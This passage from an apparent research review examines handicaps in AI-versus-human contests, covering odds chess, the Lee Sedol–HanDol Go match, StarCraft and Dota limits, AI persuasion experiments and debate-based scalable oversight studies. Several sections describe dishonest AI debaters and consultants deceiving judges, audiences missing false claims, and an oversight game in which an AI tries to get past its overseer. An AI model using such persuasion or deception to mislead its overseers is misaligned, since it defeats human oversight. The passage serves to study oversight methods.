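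Giving every player equal weight would not solve the problem, because it would introduce a bias in the other direction. If evenly matched players all stopped the first time they were ahead, their personal scores would average $\pi/4$, or about 79%. One commenter did play this way, continuing for about 70 games at queen odds until he got above 50%.

Early resignations and changes to the bots also distort the results. A second commenter admitted resigning sooner than usual, since the games don't count towards a rating and Leela always accepts another game. The bots kept improving, so people who played in different months faced bots of different strength. The author guessed that the rating estimates were too high by a couple of hundred points, and collecting another million games in the same way would not lower them. The blitz results against top-50 grandmasters probably share some of these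 problems, because those players could also decide when to play and stop.

The project's next challenge, at odds of two knights, offered a prize that could reward persistence. It would go to the first player who was ahead overall after at least ten wins, with no limit on the number of games. Ignoring draws, a player who wins only 45% of games has about a 60% chance of eventually meeting that condition.

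This kind of selection disappears if the tester fixes the handicap and the number of games before anyone plays. The Jerusalem games came close to this, with two games for each player and only a few changes of handicap between them.

### Lee Sedol against HanDol

The best-known handicap match in Go allowed even less choice, but it lasted only three games. Lee Sedol, who in 2016 became the only person to win a formal game against DeepMind's program AlphaGo, retired in November 2019. The next month he played a farewell match against HanDol, a program from the Korean company NHN that had beaten five of the country's best players without a handicap in January 2019.

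Yeo (2019), in a preview for the Korean outlet MyDaily, explains how the handicap would change after each game. Lee would start the first game with two stones on the board. If he won, the second game would be even, and if he won again, HanDol would get two stones in the third. If he lost the first game, he would get three stones in the second, and four in the third if he lost again. If he won the first and lost the second, he would go back to two stones for the third, which is what happened, according to *Go master Lee Se-dol drops to AI player in final career game* in The Korea Times.

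| Date | Lee's handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December | two stones | Lee won; HanDol resigned after 92 moves |
| 19 December | none | HanDol won |
| 21 December | two stones | HanDol won after 180 moves |

The two-stone handicap gave Lee a smaller advantage than usual because HanDol also received 7½ points of komi. Players normally drop komi when Black starts with extra stones, but HanDol's settings required it. If 7½ points is fair compensation for Black's first move, one extra stone is worth about 15 points, because it turns a disadvantage of 7½ points into an advantage of the same size. Two stones without komi would then have been worth about 22 points to Lee, and komi reduced this to about 15. Smith made the same general point in *Human vs AI handicap go* (2019) during the match.

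HanDol won one of the two games played at two stones and lost the other. The 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning at that handicap runs from about 1% to 99%, so the handicap could have been wrong by about 750 rating points in either direction. The one level game adds very little information because everybody expected HanDol to win it. Three games were also too few for the adaptive rule to settle on a handicap. Each result changed the handicap by a full stone, and the last game was played at the same handicap as the first.

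The first game shows more about how well each side had prepared. HanDol had surrounded a group of Lee's stones and raised its estimated chance of winning from about 10% to nearly 30% (Yeo, 2019). Lee's 78th move then attacked three of the surrounding stones. HanDol overlooked a standard way they could be trapped, lost them and resigned soon afterwards. Lee said that any professional would have played the move, and he was puzzled that the program hadn't anticipated it.

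HanDol's developers had done little to prepare it for handicap games, though accounts differ on how little. The same report quotes NHN as saying that the program had trained only on level games and had never played with a handicap, but it also includes a broadcast account that HanDol had studied handicap games for two months, after three years of level ones. Lee, who usually attacks, had never started a professional game with two stones either, but he practised with them for about ten days and concluded that defensive play gave him a slightly better chance. According to *Lee Se-dol beats Korean-made AI in 1st round* (Kim, 2019), commentators thought that the unusually defensive strategy had worked.

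Yoo Chang-hyuk, a professional commentating on the game, put the blunder down to poor preparation, but tests of the position by Go players on a forum only partly support him. In longshanks' *Lee Sedol v HanDol*, one participant reports that Leela Zero, another Go program, found the capture after simulating a few thousand continuations. HanDol reportedly simulated two million before answering move 78, so lack of computation wasn't the reason. But another participant found that KataGo missed Lee's 82nd move in the same fight. Programs also have blind spots in level games, and nobody replayed the position with a version of HanDol that had trained longer for handicaps, so the cause remains uncertain.

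The third game had a similar start. A later page of the discussion, *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019), says that HanDol wrongly assessed Lee's stones in the first corner as dying. This time the program recovered, drew level by about move 100 and won easily. *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'* (Lee, 2020) reports that Lee Sedol said afterwards that HanDol would not have won easily against a good junior player and was weaker than the Chinese program Jueyi. Before the match he had said that Jueyi rarely lost to people at two stones and that its occasional losses came from similar bugs.

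If Lee was right, a version of HanDol without such errors might have needed to give three stones for an even match. Before the match, Lee doubted that two stones gave him an even chance, and he said the same of his practice games. The 1–1 score does not prove that two stones was the right handicap, because it reflected how badly HanDol handled two positions.

### Camera, speed and reaction time in video games

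In video games, testers more often limit what the program can see and how fast it can act. AlphaStar won its first StarCraft II matches against two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private. It could then see the whole map at once, except for areas the rules hid from both players. A person sees only the part of the map under the camera, and moving the camera takes time and attention. DeepMind then made a version that also had to control a camera, and it lost a live match to MaNa.

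The loss suggests that seeing everything had been an advantage, since a program with that view can respond to an attack in one corner without moving its view away from another. But it was a single loss, DeepMind had changed the agent between the two matches, and MaNa had already played the earlier version and had time to think about why he lost. Canaan and colleagues note that the main criticism of AlphaStar instead concerned its extremely efficient control of many units at the same time.

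A limit on the average number of actions does little to prevent a program from acting in fast bursts, because players don't need speed evenly throughout a game. Suppose a tester allows 300 actions a minute, averaged over ten minutes. A program that uses 200 a minute for the first nine minutes has 1,200 left for the last, or 20 every second, which it can use in the battle that decides the game. Applying the limit to each minute separately still allows 250 actions in a ten-second fight, as long as the program makes only 50 in the rest of that minute. Even a limit of 25 actions in any five seconds, which is the same average, permits all 25 in one second. To rule out such bursts, the tester also has to set a minimum time between actions. Even then, the same number of actions doesn't mean the same amount of control, because a person's count includes repeated and badly aimed clicks, while a program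 can make every action useful.

A fixed reaction time has a similar weakness. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played Dota 2, reacted after 200 milliseconds, roughly as fast as a person. Canaan and colleagues report that the AI researcher Mike Cook nevertheless saw the agents interrupt spells and combine their abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. Tests of human reaction time usually have a person wait for a single expected signal. In a crowded fight, a player must also notice the right event, choose a response and move the mouse to the target. OpenAI Five received the state of every visible unit as data and could name its target directly, so it always reacted at a person's best speed, even to unexpected events. A more realistic limit would lengthen the delay when an event is unexpected or many others happen at once, though this would require measurements of people playing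 the actual game.

OpenAI also restricted the game itself. Early matches allowed only some of the game's characters, excluded a powerful monster called Roshan and gave each player an invulnerable courier to carry items. Under conditions like these, OpenAI Five beat a team of strong semi-professionals in 2018. OpenAI then lifted most of the restrictions but kept the limited choice of characters, and the program lost to professionals later that year. In April 2019 a new version beat OG, the world champions. The rules and the opponents had changed between the first two results, and the program had changed by the third, so it is unclear from these results how much the restrictions had helped the program.

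After the match against OG, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. The program won 99.4% of its competitive games, yet one team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, such a run would practically never happen. That team had presumably found a weakness that the others missed, so a handicap based on the overall winning rate would have given it far too much help.

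## Experiments with human opponents, audiences and judges

No rule determines who has won a conversation about politics, so researchers who compare AI systems with human persuaders measure how far an audience changes its mind, or ask the audience which side won. Neither method shows which side was right, but experiments with judges can, because the researchers choose questions whose answers they know.

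### Paid persuaders against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 audience members. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data. In the first three, each audience member rated a statement about UK policy by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched that person at random with an AI system or a human persuader, and the two exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes. Afterwards the audience member answered the same questions. Nobody told the audience members whether they were talking to a person.

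A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the difference between the audience's final ratings and the control group's, adjusted for what people thought beforehand. The table shows the effects of five groups of human persuaders and the AI's lead over each, in points on the rating scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Hourly pay | Effect | AI's lead |
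|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | none | £12 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 3 hours of practice | £24 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | £140 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | £30 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 8 more hours, with coaching | £30 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

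The selected laypeople were the top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every elite debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also voted on which policy statements to use.

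The researchers also used money to encourage effort. In every group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders won between £250 and £1,000. The debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI. Before the debaters were coached, their bonus came to about £8.50 a conversation.

To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner outside the laboratory could paste in prepared answers. These restrictions worked against the human side and probably widened the gap in speed, although it is hard to say by how much.

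Even so, the AI's lead did not depend on a few weak opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, including two for each debater who returned for coaching. The highest was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments. They used a method that pulls extreme results towards the group average, because a persuader with about 20 conversations can look excellent by luck.

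For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to +2.5), which may be chance.

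The AI's 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters in the table comes from a model that pools three experiments. Compared only with the AI's results in the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching (4.6 to 7.4) and 4.1 behind after it. The debaters' own scores rose by about one point, and the rest of the 1.9-point narrowing, nearly half, came from the AI scoring slightly lower the second time.

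### The AI at human speed and length

The second experiment also limited the AI's message length and writing speed, which removed its lead over the coached debaters. Under these limits, its messages averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, compared with 59 words and 110 seconds for the coached debaters. The AI did 4.2 points worse (2.8 to 5.5) with the limits than without them.

The limits came close to equalising the AI and the coached debaters, as each had an effect of about 9.7 points, but the random laypeople would still have been about five points behind. Without limits, the AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy statements, and it was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. Some of the variation between statements is noise, but a limit that produces a tie on average is probably too light for some topics and too heavy for others.

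Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it delivers, and they have evidence for this besides the tie. Across 13 conditions, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In a model that included both claims and words, claims had the stronger association. The limits also lowered audience members' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned from it by about 12 points each, about twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them.

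However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters increased their claims by 54%, from roughly 3 per conversation to 4.6. The AI made about 12 under the limits, more than twice as many, and only tied. Either the debaters made up the difference in some other way, or claims are less persuasive when the AI has to fit them into 55 words.

The limits may also have hurt the AI for reasons unrelated to information. Its instructions were to lead with facts, which had worked best in earlier research on an AI with no length limit. Instructions written for short messages might have worked better, just as Leela played better a piece down once its developers had trained it for odds games. Slower replies may also have given people more time to think of objections, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues raise. Two more conditions, one with short, instant messages and one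 with long, slow ones, would help separate these explanations.

### Donations and later opinions

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each audience member could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group (16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6).

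This experiment had no condition with limits on speed or length, and there is some reason to doubt that the tie with the coached debaters would extend to donations. In earlier work on political action, information-dense conversations had been less effective at getting people to act. Here, the AI's biggest advantage in audience ratings was in getting people to make concrete plans to give, which it might be able to do in 55 words.

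Most of the opinion change had worn off by the follow-up survey. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to +1.9). The AI's remaining lead is so small that a much lighter limit might have removed it, but testing this would take far more conversations.

### Debates before an audience

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had written which side. They chose a winner and scored the debaters on 11 qualities.

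The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. The win rate presumably counts individual ratings, since 256 of 500 is exactly 51.2%. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 8 Elo points. The 95% confidence interval would be about 30 points either way if the five ratings of each debate were independent, and nearly 70 if raters of the same debate always agreed. On either assumption, the model and the human debaters were close to even, although no handicap was designed to make them so.

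Debaters might not match the models in the later persuasion experiments, most of which were more than a year newer. The human debaters also differed, and nobody has given both groups the same test.

The measures also differ. An Oxford-style rater reads an argument between two sides and decides who argued better, while an audience member in a persuasion experiment hears one side and reports an opinion. The two measures are related, since raters' own views tended to move towards the side they had picked. But a 4.6-point lead in attitude change can't be converted to an Elo difference unless the researchers also report how often one persuader moves people further than another. The format matters too, because a persuader can make 37 claims to someone who knows little about the topic, whereas in a debate a prepared opponent could attack each of them.

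Llama generally scored higher than the human debaters on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. It may therefore have won some debates on style. Researchers can't tell from Oxford-style debates whether that is a problem, because the motions have no reference answers.

Audiences are poor at noticing false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Handicapping the stronger persuader until both sides have equal influence would therefore not make the audience any more likely to end up with the truth.

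### Judges who cannot read the story

To test whether a judge can find the truth, researchers need questions that have a known answer but that the judge can't answer alone. Early experiments used reading comprehension questions about a short science-fiction story that only the debaters had, and the judge chose between one right and one wrong answer. Results were poor at first. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help human judges.

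*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used longer debates, in which the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Nineteen people, mostly from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted exact quotations from the story, so the judge knew they were genuine. In consultancy, the single expert got twice the allowance, so the judge read about as much per round as in debate.

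With human experts, judges were correct 84% of the time in debates and 74% of the time in consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates, so debate's advantage came from the second expert rather than from more evidence. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

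The judges were less successful by the researchers' own scoring rule than these accuracies suggest. A judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Saying 50% at the start and stopping there scores −1. The average was −0.89 after debates between people but −1.24 after consultancies, and −1.20 and −1.16 when GPT-4 took the experts' roles. In three of the four settings, then, judges would have scored better by declaring themselves undecided at once. The charge for extra rounds is part of the reason, and overconfidence is another: a judge who gives the correct answer only a 5% chance loses more than four points.

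*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* replaced the human experts with GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model selected the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had a limit of 900 words, so each debater had 150 words per round and each consultant had 300. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

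Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Their accuracy was the same whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. In the debates that judges read as transcripts, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. A tester could use such a threshold as a burden of proof, rejecting the AI's answer whenever the judge's confidence falls below it.

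The verified quotations gave the judge a large advantage. The researchers point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had never read the original would have no way to tell. The word limits kept the amount of reading equal between protocols and were not designed to offset the debaters' strength. Nobody tested whether human judges would do better with a different limit.

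### When the AI is usually right

Consultancy assigns the AI the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. A deployed system would more likely be right on most questions but not all. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges in that situation. In its first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. The participants knew it was usually but not always right.

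Half of the judges first read the model's arguments for both answers and then talked to it freely, while the others only talked to it. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. If a model is right three times in four, a judge who accepts every answer scores 75%, and a fall of three percentage points in accuracy on the model's right answers cancels a rise of nine points on its wrong ones. Extra scrutiny can therefore easily lose as much accuracy as it gains.

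In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online, and some also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones, and the advice gave no overall advantage. Independent research helps only if people look for evidence against what they already believe.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had beaten both people alone and the model alone. They concluded that part of the success came from people using knowledge that the model lacked. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right, which suggests that many accepted its answer when they had none of their own. The benefit of people's own knowledge should shrink as models' knowledge grows, so results with older models may overstate how well people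 can supervise newer ones.

### Judges without a source text

A more recent experiment, reported by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did not use a hidden story. The researchers recruited 507 people through an online platform to judge one debate each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were not experts in the topics, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

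Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). It fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, corrects people's judgements.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than the p-value suggests. The judges started below 50%, so a debate that confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by about nine points. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, which gives the final accuracy a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. Including other participants, who judged a debate alone before discussing it in groups, raises the figure to 61.3% of a little over 200 judges, which is more clearly better than guessing.

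The comparison between debate and consultancy remains uncertain. The difference in final accuracy is about nine percentage points, with an interval from roughly −6 to +24. Debate looks much better when measured by how much judges improved, but its judges also had more room to improve.

Even at 61%, these judges were far less accurate than those in the earlier debates about stories, who reached 88%. One likely reason is that a verified quotation can settle a question about a story, while these judges had to decide whom to believe. But the earlier researchers also trained their judges for weeks and kept only 21 of the 30 they recruited. The new judges had no practice, and many started with a false belief.

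Carro and colleagues also tried giving the weaker side more judges. When they combined individual verdicts into group votes that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This was four points higher than the accuracy of judges who read a debate and decided alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Letting people discuss the debate in groups of two to four did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

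### Telling judges whether they were right

The experiments differed in how much feedback judges received. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, everyone saw the correct answer as soon as the judge had decided, because the researchers could collect only a limited number of debates and wanted judges to learn quickly from their mistakes. In the experiment that produced the 88% result, judges received no feedback after their initial training, so that they would not keep improving during the test. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only once, so there were no later judgments for feedback to affect.

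Comparing these experiments doesn't show how much feedback helps, because they also differed in their debaters, judges and rules. A direct test would give feedback to a randomly chosen half of the judges. The result would matter for handicaps, since judges who learn from feedback on every verdict may need less help by the end of a test than at the start.

All of this feedback relied on an answer key. In the reading experiments, the question writers supplied the key, and the researchers kept only questions on which readers with the whole story and unlimited time had agreed. Even then, debaters who had read the stories considered some of the answers marked correct to be arguable or wrong. From their ratings, the researchers estimated that a judge could realistically reach only about 92.5% accuracy. By that estimate, even an excellent judge would receive feedback that they were wrong on about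 one question in 13.

Without an answer key, someone has to find the answer by a slower method that doesn't rely on the debaters, such as repeating an experiment to check a disputed scientific claim or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. Because this takes a lot of time and work, a tester would check only some of the verdicts. The tester should choose them at random, since checking only easy cases would show the judges only how well they do on easy cases.

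Even a small sample of verdicts can take a lot of work to collect, and it gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. If a judge is right 80% of the time, an estimate based on 50 checked verdicts has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If accuracy is 84% under one protocol and 74% under another, an experiment would need about 250 checked verdicts under each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

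There are easier substitutes for checking judges against an answer key, but they have known weaknesses. The study that kept 21 of its 30 judges selected them by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, to avoid using the answer key. But judges can also agree because the same false argument has convinced them all. Confidence correlated with accuracy in both recent sets of debates, but Recchia and colleagues found that confidence can rise after research into a wrong answer.

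Persuasion experiments avoid this problem because the result is the audience's change of opinion, which the researchers have within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues still gave persuaders no feedback on their persuasiveness until the coaching sessions. Before then, the selected laypeople had learned only whether they had advanced in the tournament. The debaters' performance hardly changed after they saw their results, so late feedback was probably not the main reason they had lost.

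### Adjusting a limit to length or to results

None of these experiments reports changing a handicap in response to who was winning or how often the judge was right. The closest is the daily adjustment of the AI's word limit in the persuasion experiments. If a fraction $p$ of the planned conversations is complete and the AI's messages have averaged $M$ words so far, the next target is

$$\ell = \frac{E - pM}{1-p}$$

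where $E$ is the intended average. Suppose $E$ is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations. The next target is then 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. Late in the experiment the corrections become severe. An average of 55 words after 90% of conversations would call for a target of 15, so the AI's messages could have the right average length while differing a great deal from one day to the next.

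The same experiment could have adjusted the word limit based on measured persuasion instead, since each result arrives within minutes, but the results would have been noisy. The final comparison used 1,396 conversations with the limited AI and 1,081 with coached debaters, and its standard error was about 0.8 points. With 100 conversations on each side, the standard error would have been about 3 points, nearly as large as the 4.1-point lead that the handicap was meant to remove. A tester who changed the limit after every batch of that size would mostly be reacting to chance, so the changes would have to be small or the batches much larger.

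## Experiments in which a weaker model replaces the human judge

Researchers can test far more conditions when a weaker AI model replaces the human judge, because they do not need more people for each one. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million calls to language models. They could also choose the strength gap by keeping the same debaters and using judges of different ability. When the questions have known answers, researchers learn immediately whether the judge was right. An adaptive handicap would be easy to run in such experiments, but the researchers in this section all set their conditions in advance.

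The drawback is that a weak model may not make the same mistakes as a person. The 2026 study in which 507 people judged debates found that people corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI models did not. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which leaves them with little practice at judging arguments.

In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025), the weakest of the seven judges, Mistral 7B, repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, whereas a person could have named a winner without understanding the debate. When Mistral 7B failed, the software awarded the debate to whoever was defending the official answer. Four debaters of very different ability finished with between 149 and 151 wins each.

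### Less information or less ability

Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant, and the same model and three weaker ones as judges. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read, as in the experiments with people. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters and differed from them only in ability.

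Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They consider this an easy win for debate, because the judge in a consultancy then hears only the wrong side in half the cases. Beating a judge who answers alone is harder. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate beat a judge who answered without the article but not one who had read it. On the other tasks, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

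Letting the judge read the article therefore worked better as a handicap than adding a second debater. But a tester can do this only when the information the judge lacks is in a text the judge can understand. When the judge lacked ability rather than information, there was no article to provide, and adding a second debater helped little.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself. A consultant convinced the judge as often when that answer was wrong as when it was right. With an opposing debater, the judge did slightly worse when the AI had chosen correctly and much better when it had not. Adding an opponent thus has an effect similar to raising the burden of proof. Whether it reduces total errors depends on how often the AI is wrong.

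### A critic for code, logic and mathematics

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models and hid nothing from the judge. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. An equally strong critic reads the solution, says whether it agrees, and argues for its own view. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Consultancy follows the same steps without the critic.

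The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The same researchers added about 740 mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for a category combines the share of its members that the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it names that category. Because macro-F1 counts both categories equally, a judge can't do well by accepting everything. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the proposer, for example, a judge that accepted every solution would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

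| Task | Debaters | Judge | Consultancy | Solution only | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.719 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.661 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.739 |
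| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.535 | 0.641 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, a judge that saw only the solution did as well as one that read the debate. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's speeches had misled the judge. In all three mathematics rows, limiting the consultant to its solution improved the judge's score. The same handicap lowered the score for the Gemini pair on logic and the stronger Qwen pair on code, where the consultant's explanations evidently helped.

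The difference in ability between debater and judge does not predict how much a critic helps. On code, Qwen3.5-122B solves 73.7% of the problems by itself and its judge solves 65.2%. The gpt-oss pair has almost the same gap, at 67.7% and 59.0%. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the Qwen judge's balanced accuracy (which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions) by 14.3 percentage points. It raised the gpt-oss judge's by 1.1 points, which may be due to chance.

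Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. On code, the gpt-oss critic was no better than its judge. The judge also checked less when it had a critic, and the share of its correct verdicts that included a check of its own fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers derived it from only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so they can't tell which matters more.

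Some of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the stronger Qwen pair's improvement on code fell from 14.0 to 7.3 macro-F1 points, mainly because the judge did better in consultancies.

### When the critic is wrong

A judge that relies on a critic does badly when the critic makes a mistake. The judge's recall is the share of cases in a category that it identifies correctly. For the gpt-oss pair, recall fell from 90% when the critic was right to 56% when it was wrong. It fell from 88% to 47% for the stronger Qwen pair and from 78% to 52% for the weaker Qwen pair.

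These figures suggest that the judges deferred to the critic only part of the time, although Elasky and colleagues think they probably accepted its opinion without question. A judge that always followed the critic would have a recall of 100% when the critic was right and zero when it was wrong, but these judges still got about half of the cases right when the critic was wrong. Part of the fall in recall must also come from the difficulty of the problems, because both critics and judges make more mistakes on hard ones.

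The judge and critic always came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots that a judge from another family would not have. Whenever the proposer and critic both wrote in the same round, the judge read the critic's speech second, which may have given the critic an advantage.

Julian Michael, who worked on *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, raised a more basic objection in the comments on the post. He considers the protocol closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer. The results therefore show that a weak judge benefits from a second opinion that is usually sincere, but they provide little evidence about a critic that is trying to deceive.

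Further argument after the critic's opening added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues also found that changing the number of turns had little effect. So on tasks like these, an extra turn for the weaker side is probably worth very little as a handicap.

### Giving the weaker debater the right answer

Cao and Zhao used debate to rank models rather than to find answers, and they gave one side a large fixed advantage. One debater received the official answer and defended it. The other had to reject that answer and argue for an alternative. The judge didn't know which answer was official, and if neither debater had won after five rounds, the win went to the defender.

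Mistral 7B defended the answer that the benchmark marks as correct, but it won 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3, so the judge picked the wrong answer in roughly nine debates out of ten. This is about five wins on 50 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. That interval puts Mistral 7B between about 220 and 590 Elo points behind, even with the right answer and the tie-break in its favour.

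A second comparison gives a rough estimate of the advantage. Llama 3.1 8B won 12% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when attacking the official answer and 22% when defending it. The difference corresponds to about 125 rating points, with a standard error of nearly 100.

The measured gap between two debaters also depends on the judge. In a smaller tournament, six of the seven judges ranked the four debaters in the same order. But the strongest debater won 233 of its 300 debates with GPT-4o mini as judge and only 167 with Llama 3.1 8B. Those scores correspond to leads of about 215 and 40 rating points over its average opponent. A weak judge's verdicts are noisier, which makes the debaters look closer in strength. A tester who used the weaker judge to set a handicap would make it far too small for the better judge.

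### Ratings for the overseer and the overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it, and studied how the game changes as both sides become more capable. Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each, because a model that is good at deceiving others may be poor at detecting deception.

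They then compared these ratings with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. They used it as a rough measure of general ability. If $g$ is a model's general rating, its rating in a particular role is

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ the model can't play the game properly, so small improvements don't help. Above $g_2$ it already plays as well as the game allows, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. In between, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points in that role. If $\alpha$ is a quarter, a 400-point gap in general ability within this range is only a 100-point gap in the role, so a handicap based on the general ratings would be four times too large.

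In the Debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the AI under oversight. In Mafia, a party game, the overseers are five villagers who try to identify one secret opponent. The opponent eliminates a player each night, and the whole group votes to eliminate one each day.

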